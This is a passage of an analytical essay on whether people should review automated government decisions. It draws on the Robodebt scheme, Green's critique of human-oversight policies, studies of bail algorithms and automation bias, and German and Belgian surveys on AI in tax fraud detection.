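A reviewer who only checked that the software had followed the rule would not have helped. In the invented example, A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000, and the A$3,900 follows correctly. To prevent the debt, the reviewer would have needed the student's payslips and the authority to drop the claim when the department had no evidence for a particular fortnight. Robodebt instead made recipients look for the evidence, and they might need to find payslips from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. They could respond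 before the department demanded the money, but the burden of proof made it hard to do so effectively.

The online system worked so badly that the department later had to bring in large numbers of staff, many on short-term contracts, to deal with enquiries. Averaging nevertheless continued until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that managers consult frontline staff on new programmes and respond to their feedback, which suggests that staff could see problems but not fix them.

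Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but winning there freed a recipient only from her own debt, and the department could go on using the same rule against everybody else. An appeal to a human protects other people only if somebody in charge of the rule learns from the result. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions with important legal conclusions, and that the agency running the benefits system tell senior officials about significant cases.

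The failure of outside oversight weakens the case for relying on checks of the system as a whole. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It also found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials in the other department while they were preparing the proposal in 2015.

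The anti-corruption body classed both officials' actions as serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people. It did not refer either to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Its findings came more than a decade after the events of early 2015, but they identified people who had to answer for what they had done. If case officers had signed each debt notice, they would have been easier to find but much less responsible.

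The Royal Commission's remedies are also more modest than its criticism of automation might suggest. None of its 57 recommendations would require a human to approve every automated decision. It wanted a clear path to review, a plain explanation of how the process works, and rules that independent experts could examine. It also proposed a body to audit automated systems. It came closest to requiring a human beforehand in its advice on debt collection, the stage at which a mistake begins to do harm. It said staff should consider each person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt, and should normally hold off while the person disputes it.

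### Reasons instead of a human

A critic might object that people want an explanation more than they want a human. If so, an authority could automate a decision and satisfy most people by telling them clearly why it went against them.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods. They recruited 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas to match the population by age, gender and education. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a student applying for a master's degree. They then read the authority's decision in each case and rated how fair the result and the applicant's treatment were, each from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the two ratings.

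The letters carried an official's signature for half the participants and stated that the decision was fully automated for the rest. The researchers also tested five versions of the reasons. One gave no reasons, one only mentioned the applicable regulations, and one set out the general criteria. The other two added an explanation of either what had caused the result in the individual case, such as a lack of places at the centres the mother had chosen, or what would have changed it, such as choosing centres further away.

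The table compares each version with a signed letter that gave no reasons. The figures come from the researchers' regression estimates, which adjust for participants' age, gender, education and parenthood.

| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| A mention of the regulations | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
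| What caused the result | +0.82 | +0.64 |

People rated human decisions as fairer in every version, but individual reasons greatly reduced the difference. In the unadjusted averages, the gap was 0.17 points when the letter explained what caused the result and 0.21 when it explained what would have changed it. It was more than 0.47 in each of the other versions. Participants also rated an automated decision with individual reasons above a human decision that gave only the general criteria. On this evidence, an authority that can provide only a human decision or individual reasons would do better to provide the reasons.

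With individual reasons, the gap narrowed more in some cases than in others. It almost disappeared in university admissions, at 0.06 and 0.08 points, but remained significant for daycare places, at 0.26 and 0.36. For the asylum seeker, it was 0.18 and 0.22, too small to distinguish from chance, though this does not prove that people saw no difference.

Henning and Langenbach chose decisions with fairly clear criteria and direct reasons, and they leave open what happens when a decision is more complicated or requires discretion. None of their scenarios involved an accusation of wrongdoing. Unlike a mother who learns that a daycare centre is full, a taxpayer who receives a fraud penalty has reason to feel that the authority has judged their character. The study is therefore least informative about accusations of wrongdoing, where the argument from dignity is strongest.

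A decision can also seem fairer without being better. Merely mentioning the regulations raised the fairness ratings of both human and automated decisions, although it told the applicant almost nothing. Robodebt could have sent the hypothetical student a clear, personal explanation that her employer had paid her A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight, and that she had reported nothing. She might even have found it convincing at first. The letter would let her spot the false assumption about when she earned the money, but she would still need someone who could cancel the debt.

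Reasons and human review therefore work better together than as substitutes, at least when the authority may have its facts wrong. German administrative law allows exceptions to the duty to give reasons when an authority automates a decision, even though in the experiment individual reasons raised perceived fairness most for automated decisions.

In tax enforcement, the best kind of reason to give someone depends on the stage of the case. When the authority selects the café owner for an audit, it cannot tell her what would have kept her off the list without revealing its selection rules. But once it disallows the deduction, it can explain which journeys it rejected and why without revealing how the software chose her, and she can then tell an official about the weddings.

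## The case for checking the system instead of each decision

Human review protects the café owner only if the reviewer can tell a wrong decision from a right one. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people mostly cannot, and that laws relying on them to do so can give governments false confidence in bad software. He instead proposes institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify the whole system and prove that any human review of its decisions works before using an algorithm.

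### What 41 policies expect of reviewers

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned disputed risk scores in the United States, which criminal courts use to help decide how to deal with defendants and child welfare staff in Allegheny County use to help choose which families to investigate. He found three approaches to oversight.

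| Approach | Documents | What they ask for | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A human somewhere in the process, or safeguards if there is none | A token human is enough to escape the rule |
| Emphasise discretion | 14 | An official who is free to depart from the algorithm | People usually depart from it in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A reviewer who can disagree, understands the system and weighs all the information | No document defines "meaningful", and the three conditions are either very hard to meet or unlikely to improve decisions |

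A person usually makes the final decision already in courts and child welfare offices, so restricting fully automated decisions changes little there. Twelve of the laws and bills also let people request human review afterwards. Green expects that many people will not know how to request it, and that those who do may wait a long time while the harm continues.

The other two approaches depend on how well people judge a machine's output. One danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A tax official might miss an obviously false invoice because the software didn't flag it, or disallow the café owner's van because the software did flag it, despite a logbook that supports her. Green cites research in London in which police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also reject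 good advice. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people.

Explaining the output to the reviewer may not help. Green reports studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. The German experiment, in which individual reasons made decisions seem fairer, doesn't contradict this, because its readers were judging a letter to an applicant, not checking a model. The café owner knows about the weddings and can spot what an explanation leaves out, but the official may have nothing to compare it with.

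An agency usually buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green considers checking a prediction harder than making one from scratch.

If software is nearly always right, a good reviewer should nearly always agree with it, though some official guidance does not count someone who does so as a reviewer. Little can therefore be learned from the number of overrides alone, and if an authority set its officials a quota, they would override the software even when there was nothing to correct. Green's answer to software that needs frequent correction is to improve it or stop using it.

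### Who takes the blame

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief said the investigation had failed, not the technology. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

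Green finds the same convenience in Austria, where the public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. The Wisconsin Supreme Court came close to contradicting itself in *State v. Loomis*. It allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that the court's worries about its accuracy still apply if it is.

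His argument about blame would hold even if reviewers were excellent. They would correct the errors of a system that perhaps should not exist, which would make the system harder to oppose. But removing the reviewer does not by itself shift blame to the people in charge, as the long wait for corruption findings over Robodebt showed. A named person has to be responsible for the system, whether or not anyone reviews its decisions.

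### Justifying the system before using it

In the first of the two stages Green proposes, the agency writes a report explaining why the algorithm is suitable. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be forbidden outright. For the rest, suitability depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
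|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides mainly or alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Adding undeclared bank interest to a tax bill probably belongs at the top left, where Green thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse. Deciding whether the café owner lied belongs on the right, no matter how good the software is.

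If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test how well they work together. Green suggests quick, cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring those officials, for instance to check whether their overrides differ by race. Everyone should assume that human review does not work unless the agency can show that it does.

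In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and cannot use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

Tax enforcement fits the second stage badly. Green wants the source code and training data to be open, but a tax authority has reason to hide its rules for selecting returns. It could show them to a parliamentary committee or an independent auditor and publish only the test results, but the public would then have to trust those few people. Overseers can also be misled, as happened with Robodebt, when an official misled the Ombudsman who was supposed to check it.

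Oversight can cover both the system and individual decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes three layers of oversight and applies them to software that assesses job applicants from transcribed speech. The transcription may make more errors for some applicants than for others. Someone who notices this in one case can ignore the software's assessment and judge the applicant independently. Staff who oversee the system can stop the assessment software, and compliance staff can also suggest how to make it fairer. Each layer reports to the others. Robodebt lacked this reporting between layers, so frontline staff could see problems but no one changed the rule in response.

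### Errors corrected and errors added

A reviewer can correct wrong decisions and spoil right ones. Review makes decisions more accurate only when

share of decisions that are wrong × share of those she corrects > share that are right × share of those she spoils.

As an invented example, suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1,000 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes only 5% of the right ones removes 400 errors and adds 450, a net increase of 50. If the software had got 3,000 wrong, the same reviewer would have removed 1,200 errors and added 350, a net reduction of 850. This is why review is most useful for bad software, which Green would not let an agency use.

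*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either theoretical or based on controlled experiments with made-up checking tasks. Research on bail decisions in the United States is a valuable exception, because courts record what happens to the people judges release.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

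A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them reoffend, even if her judgement is excellent. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same rate of release. If she released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared her results with the results of releasing the 80 the algorithm ranked safest. Some of those 80 were people she had detained, so nobody knew how they would have behaved. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone, so the researchers could estimate the missing results from similar defendants whom those judges had released.

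On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The result applies more closely to an official who reads files than to a judge in a full trial. The judges in the study usually decided from a short report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Their only lawful aim was to prevent misconduct while releasing most people. An official setting a penalty has more to weigh, so departing from the software may not be a mistake.

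*Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Sele and Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, describes a laboratory experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, had to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. The two estimates were almost identical, but the students knew only that both sources were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% chose the model. When they could adjust it, the share choosing the model rose by 7 percentage points.

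A human in the loop thus made the algorithm more popular, and the students felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust an estimate that was badly wrong than one that was nearly right, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to change the estimate by less. Human review therefore worked worst on serious errors, which people often say it is there to catch. Students guessing at strangers' marks have little to go on, however, and an experienced auditor may do better.

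Evidence from other fields is mixed. In the studies that Angelova and colleagues review, managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires, and most of doctors' departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

### Deference and stereotypes

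If reviewers always followed the software's recommendations, they would waste money but add no errors. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people do follow them. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a score out of 10 for future performance and a short written evaluation from a personnel officer. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half read that human consultants had.

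| Participants | Dismissed the teacher with the algorithm's lowest score | Dismissed the teacher with the consultants' lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. None of the experiments therefore found automation bias, at least in the sense of trusting a machine more than a person. Most participants ignored the scores even though the researchers had told them the scores were 95% accurate. The experiments cannot show whether the participants decided well, because the task had no right answer.

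The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches one's stereotypes. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname, and for others she was called El Amrani, a common surname among people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% dismissed her when she had the Dutch name and 12.3% when she had the Moroccan one. This is modest evidence, since the difference passes the usual statistical threshold only in a one-sided test. The researchers had planned that test because they expected an effect in that direction. They had also expected an algorithm to worsen the prejudice by making it seem objective, but found no sign that it did.

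Among civil servants the pattern reversed. They dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name in 5.0% of cases and the one with the Dutch name in 8.3%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this experiment in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families, many of foreign descent, of fraud. About a third of the participants named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm, and many of them criticised it unprompted. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination, which would mean that selective adherence can change. It would also mean that an authority has to keep its officials alert after press coverage fades.

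### How a reviewer can bring bias back

An official who reviews the software's output can bring back the prejudice that automation was meant to remove by overriding some of its decisions. Suppose the software fairly flags 100 businesses whose owners have local-sounding names and 100 whose owners have foreign-sounding names. She drops 30 from the first group because their owners' explanations seem believable to her, but only 15 from the second. Auditors then visit 70 businesses in the first group and 85 in the second. This can happen even if she adds no businesses to the list and doesn't think of herself as prejudiced.

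The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made 12 choices between two job applicants or two loan applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked those who did well.

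About a third of the professionals worked alone, a third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

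The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. When the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always taking its advice.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. The fair AI removed this bias, while the generic one led them to favour men over women and also put Italians at a disadvantage. Human review therefore did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as strongly with either AI as without one. Most rated nationality as more important than gender, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

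Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were averse to algorithms and did not show automation bias. The ETH students, however, were reluctant to adjust the model's estimates. How far people defer to software evidently depends on the task. But in both experiments, people relied no more on good advice than on bad. A reviewer who cannot favor good advice offers little protection, whether she defers too much or too little.

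The Dutch benefits scandal involved both sources of bias in a real tax administration. The authorities' algorithm used nationality to help flag applications as high risk, and employees then checked the flagged ones by hand. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recount that the data protection authority found both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations discriminatory, so the human check did not protect the families.

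Prejudice is therefore a stronger reason to leave the official out than it first appeared, but only if the software is fair, which someone has to check. These experiments did not test the effect of bribery. A corrupt override may look like poor judgement in the records, so a test of reviewers' accuracy could reveal a problem without identifying corruption as the cause.

### Reviewers who know something the software does not

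The bail judges who beat the algorithm are the best evidence for keeping people involved. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

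The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by news of an unrelated case. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows that their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points after they heard that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges' release rate stayed about the same after such news.

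Letting only the good reviewers override the system would be difficult because they are hard to identify. The better judges and the others had similar experience, politics and demographics. The one notable difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Even with 37,855 cases, the researchers could estimate what share of judges were good but could not reliably identify them, and a tax office with 20 reviewers would have even more trouble.

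It could instead let officials drop a flag only if they record a fact that the software did not have, such as the weddings. Officials could then still contribute what they know, but would have less room to act on a general impression. The bail study did not test such a rule, but its results suggest that one would help. Green mentions that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors, so useful review is possible outside the courts too.

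### Time, authority and training

Defenders of human review can also argue that most reviewers have never had the conditions they need to do the job well. They are busy and untrained, and disagreeing with the software may hurt their careers. Some of the evidence suggests that better conditions help.

Tools can improve human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the other side does not respond. Across 204 paired reviews, people with the assistant were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They became better at rejecting claims that should fail, and did not seem to miss more valid ones as a result. But the assistant was helping people check documents against a list of requirements, and checking the software itself may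 be harder.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports less encouraging results from three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. With the existing display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. Officials given a display like this would probably say it helped, even if their decisions were no more accurate.

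Green says that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. He is more hopeful about asking reviewers to form a preliminary view before they see the software's output. This has improved joint decisions in some experiments. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which followed the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recommends training, clear guidelines on when to override, and data on reviewers' own records. The professionals had asked for this kind of guidance, but the experiment did not test whether it works.

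Authority is not enough, because the bail judges had plenty of it. Outside pressure does not reliably help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct barely changed, and the judges returned to their earlier behavior afterwards.

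Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, perhaps because judges expected less blame if they had followed advice and the released defendant then committed a crime. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same. A tax official may also fear blame if she drops a flag and the taxpayer turns out to have committed fraud. Showing her the reasons for suspicion without the words "audit recommended" might make it easier for her to judge the case herself.

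It is harder to say whether more time would help, because the bail judges' results do not show what they would have decided with an extra hour and the defendant in the room. More time also would not help with cases the reviewer never sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory test of one model on one task, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If software passes on only the cases it marks as uncertain, nobody reviews the mistakes it makes with confidence.

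A tax authority can test its reviewers more easily than a court can test its judges. Nobody can find out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, but a tax authority can audit a random sample of the returns its officials dropped. If those audits uncover as much unpaid tax as audits of the returns the officials kept for audit, the officials' choices are adding nothing. The same sample would show whether officials are too lenient with certain groups, and the authority might also catch an official who takes bribes.

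No such test is available when people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that reviewers must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that without an agreed correct outcome it is hard to tell whether the software unduly influenced them. Two honest officials can differ over whether the café owner was careless or lied, and another audit won't settle it. The authority can measure how often its officials agree, but it cannot provide the proof of accuracy that Green demands. These are also the decisions for which he most wants a human.

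## What the public wants in tax fraud detection

Taxpayers may want or reject an official's involvement in tax fraud detection regardless of whether it reduces errors. The German survey by Kieslich and colleagues is the main evidence that people would rather leave humans out. Its respondents gave slightly higher average ratings to systems without human supervision. But that result depends almost entirely on one of the eight hypothetical systems they rated, and it is unclear how the survey described supervision to them.

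### Seven principles on eight cards

The market research institute forsa collected the answers online in March 2021, from a panel representing adults in Germany who use the internet at least occasionally. The researchers kept the answers of 1,099 of the 1,204 participants. Nearly all the others had rated every system the same, which shows no preference for one design over another.

Respondents read a short text about AI in tax fraud detection, which described seven principles drawn from a review of 84 ethics guidelines. They then saw eight cards in random order. Each card described a possible system, with a green tick beside each principle it satisfied and a red cross beside each one it did not. Respondents rated each system from 1 (did not like it at all) to 7 (really liked it).

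This is a conjoint survey, in which people rate packages of features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. People tend to approve of every principle when asked about one at a time, but rating imperfect packages makes them weigh one principle against another. Each principle's part-worth is the average number of rating points that a tick for it adds.

| Principle | What a tick meant | Part-worth |
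|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The tax authority bears full responsibility for damage from false accusations | 0.80 |
| Fairness | The system does not systematically disadvantage any group | 0.66 |
| Security | Protection against hackers is always up to date | 0.66 |
| Privacy | The system uses only the data it needs, and nobody uses them for anything else | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | The system makes almost no errors | 0.64 |
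| Explainability | Everyone the system flags gets an explanation they can understand | 0.57 |
| Machine autonomy | The system alone identifies suspicious cases, without human supervision | 0.32 |

Kieslich and colleagues conclude that Germans consider the principles about equally important. This fairly describes the first six, but machine autonomy counts for less than half as much as accountability. Its part-worth is still positive, which the researchers interpret as a wish for unbiased fraud detection. They report no questions about corruption or trust in tax officials, so the survey cannot show whether anyone was thinking of bribes.

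The choice of autonomy also applied only to identifying suspicious cases. Even taken at face value, the result supports leaving officials out of scoring and perhaps audit selection, but not out of assessments or penalties.

### Five groups of respondents

Respondents' preferences varied widely around the average. The researchers sorted respondents with similar part-worths into five groups and named each group after what it seemed to want. The effect of the autonomy tick in the table is calculated from each group's average ratings of the eight cards.

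| Group | Share of respondents | What mattered most to them | Effect of the autonomy tick | Rating of the card with all seven ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically Concerned | 31% | All the principles | +1.05 | 6.34 |
| Indifferent | 24% | Nothing very much | +0.40 | 4.40 |
| Safety Concerned | 15% | Privacy, security and accountability | +0.15 | 6.14 |
| Fairness Concerned | 15% | Fairness, accuracy and accountability | +0.08 | 6.05 |
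| Human in the Loop | 14% | Human supervision | −1.03 | 2.82 |

Of the eight systems, the Human in the Loop group least liked the one that offered accuracy, explanations, privacy and everything else on the list, but no human supervision. The group preferred all the others, even though they offered less. About one in seven Germans therefore seems to see supervision as close to a condition for accepting the system. A tax authority that followed average preferences would give these people the design they like least.

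Supervision hardly mattered to the two groups concerned with safety and fairness. Most of the positive average comes from the Ethically Concerned, and most of the rest from the Indifferent. There is stronger evidence that the Indifferent support autonomy, because they rated the three other cards with an autonomy tick slightly above the four without one, even though those three offered fewer of the other principles. But their preference was mild, and they gave every card a middling rating.

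Neither age nor distrust of AI explains who wanted a human. Members of the Human in the Loop group were older on average than the Fairness Concerned (49.5 years compared with 40.5) and trusted AI less (5.5 out of 10 compared with 6.4). But the autonomy tick raised the ratings given by the Indifferent, who were just as old as the Human in the Loop group and trusted AI about as little (5.6).

The 14% figure also depends on how the researchers grouped people. Their method suggested either five or eleven groups, and they chose five because the result was easier to interpret. Using eleven might have revealed that some people in the other four groups also wanted a human.

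### How one card produces the result

Whether the average preference is real depends on the individual cards. Each card's rating below is calculated by averaging the five groups' average ratings, weighted by group size.

| Card | Principles ticked, apart from autonomy | Autonomy ticked | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Explainability, fairness, security | No | 2.89 |
| F | Explainability, accuracy, privacy | No | 2.87 |
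| G | Security, accountability, privacy | No | 3.11 |
| H | Fairness, accountability, accuracy | No | 3.09 |
| B | Explainability, accountability | Yes | 2.68 |
| C | Security, accuracy | Yes | 2.61 |
| E | Fairness, privacy | Yes | 2.64 |
| D | All six | Yes | 5.30 |

The four cards with an autonomy tick average 3.31 and the four without one average 2.99. The difference of 0.32, a preference for leaving humans out, equals the part-worth in the paper. But the preference reverses if card D is excluded, because the remaining cards with the tick average only 2.64.

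This does not prove that people dislike autonomy. Cards B, C and E would probably have scored lower even if nobody cared about supervision, because they each have only two of the other principles, while A, F, G and H have three. The part-worths allow for this difference, but only on the assumption that a tick for any principle, such as privacy, is worth the same on a card with two other ticks as on a card with six.

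That assumption may well be wrong. Some respondents may have wanted a system that met all seven principles and seen little difference between the others. Card D would then score more points than its seven ticks are worth separately. The calculation doesn't account for this effect, so it spreads the extra points over all seven principles, including autonomy.

The survey cannot show how large the bonus was. The researchers used each respondent's eight ratings to estimate seven part-worths and a starting level, eight numbers in all. Eight numbers can always match eight ratings exactly, so the fit cannot reveal a mistake in the assumption. All three rows below match the average ratings equally well.

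| Bonus for the complete card | Average worth of the other six principles | Worth of the autonomy tick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.66 | +0.32 |
| 1 point | 0.41 | +0.07 |
| 2 points | 0.16 | −0.18 |

Each extra point of bonus for card D lowers every part-worth by a quarter of a point, because D is one of the four cards on which each principle has a tick. The part-worth of autonomy reaches zero at a bonus of about 1.3 points and is negative above that. All seven part-worths fall by the same amount, so autonomy stays last however large the bonus is. The survey therefore shows quite firmly that autonomy mattered less than the other principles, but not whether people liked or disliked it.

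The answers of the Ethically Concerned suggest a bonus. They rated card D at 6.34 and every other card between 1.91 and 2.28, which looks like all or nothing. If ticks simply added up, this group would have rated a system with no ticks at about −1.1, on a scale that starts at 1. The smallest bonus that would bring that rating up to 1 is about 2.9 points. Applying that bonus to this group alone would cut the average worth of the autonomy tick across the whole sample from 0.32 to about 0.09.

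The effect of explainability is always 0.25 points higher than that of autonomy, whatever the bonus. So if Germans do not on average object to explanations, the autonomy tick cannot lower a system's score by more than about 0.25 points. Its true average effect is then between −0.25 and +0.32, which is small on a seven-point scale.

Respondents did not rate a system that satisfied the other six principles and also had human supervision, which is roughly what the European guidelines recommend. The claim that they wanted no human would be much stronger if they had preferred card D to such a system, and would have failed if they had preferred the supervised one.

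### What respondents read about supervision

The wording of the seventh principle is a more basic source of uncertainty. Kieslich and colleagues describe it as "No human supervision" in the table that defines each principle, but head its column "Control" in the appendix, which sets out the ticks and crosses on the eight cards. Elsewhere they write of "limited machine autonomy", which would mean the opposite of "No human supervision".

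The difference could reverse the finding. If the cards had a tick beside "No human supervision", the part-worth of 0.32 means that respondents preferred to leave humans out. But if the tick was beside "Control" and respondents took that to mean control by a human, it means that they preferred to keep humans in. The 14% would then be people who objected to human control, and the name given to that group would be wrong.

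The first reading is more likely. The researchers refer readers to the table of descriptions for the exact wording, and they interpret all their results accordingly. The Human in the Loop group also had the lowest average trust in AI, which would be odd if its members wanted software to work alone. The published version's abstract, in *Artificial intelligence ethics by design* (2022), again lists the principle as machine autonomy. None of this establishes which words appeared beside the tick on the German cards, so the question remains open.

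Even the more likely wording causes a problem. Respondents had just read about principles for ethical AI, and a green tick meant that a system satisfied one. The list included "no human supervision" alongside fairness and privacy, although ethics guidelines usually recommend human supervision. Anyone who glanced at the colours or counted the ticks would have given a system credit for lacking a human. A neutral card would have used words to show whether an official checks the flags, without a tick or cross to suggest which answer was better.

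### Who should choose the audits

A Belgian experiment avoids most of these difficulties. Decuypere and Van de Vijver (2023), in *Survey experiment*, told people that the tax administration would choose 100 people to check for fraud. In one version auditors chose 80 and an AI system chose 20, in another they chose 50 each, and in the third auditors chose 20 and the AI chose 80. Each respondent read only one version, so nobody could guess the experiment's purpose by comparing versions.

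Respondents then rated the procedure from 1 to 7 on four of Leventhal's criteria: ethicality, accuracy, bias suppression and consistency. In a first study with students and professionals, the average rating for bias suppression was 3.87 when auditors chose most of the cases and 4.88 when the AI did. The difference was in the same direction but smaller in a second study with 2,366 people.

| Who chose the 100 people | Bias suppression | Consistency |
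|---|---|---|
| Auditors 80, AI 20 | 4.42 | 4.36 |
| Auditors 50, AI 50 | 4.63 | 4.47 |
| Auditors 20, AI 80 | 4.82 | 4.64 |

*Towards Sustainable Tax Relations* (Kirchler, 2023), a presentation that reproduces these results, reports that all the differences are statistically significant except the one in consistency between the first two rows. The total gain in bias suppression, 0.40 points, is about a third of the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. People thus seem to believe that software treats taxpayers more evenly than auditors do. The Belgian survey measured this belief, which was only an assumption in the German survey.

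That belief did not make the procedure seem fairer overall. When Decuypere and Van de Vijver asked about fairness in general, such as whether the way the procedure worked was unfair, the AI's share made no significant difference in either study. Respondents may have seen a drawback that offset the gain, or cared less about bias than researchers expect. Either way, if a tax authority advertised its software as unprejudiced, people might believe the claim without considering the authority fairer.

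People in the larger study tended to favour an even split when asked what share of cases AI should ideally choose, but they disagreed a lot. Kirchler reports the ideal share as above 50%, which could also be right if the average was only slightly more than half. In the first study, the professionals wanted AI to choose 72% of cases on average and the students 55%, although the researchers had expected the professionals to be more sceptical.

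*Fairness perceptions of AI use by tax administration* (Decuypere and Van de Vijver, 2024) reports, in a description of its data, that giving AI a larger role raised perceived fairness more among people who distrusted the tax administration than among people who trusted it. This is what one would expect if, as the argument about corruption holds, people want software because they doubt the officials. However, the effect was small, and the questions about trust covered competence and goodwill as well as integrity, so people who think auditors are honest but careless would show the same pattern.

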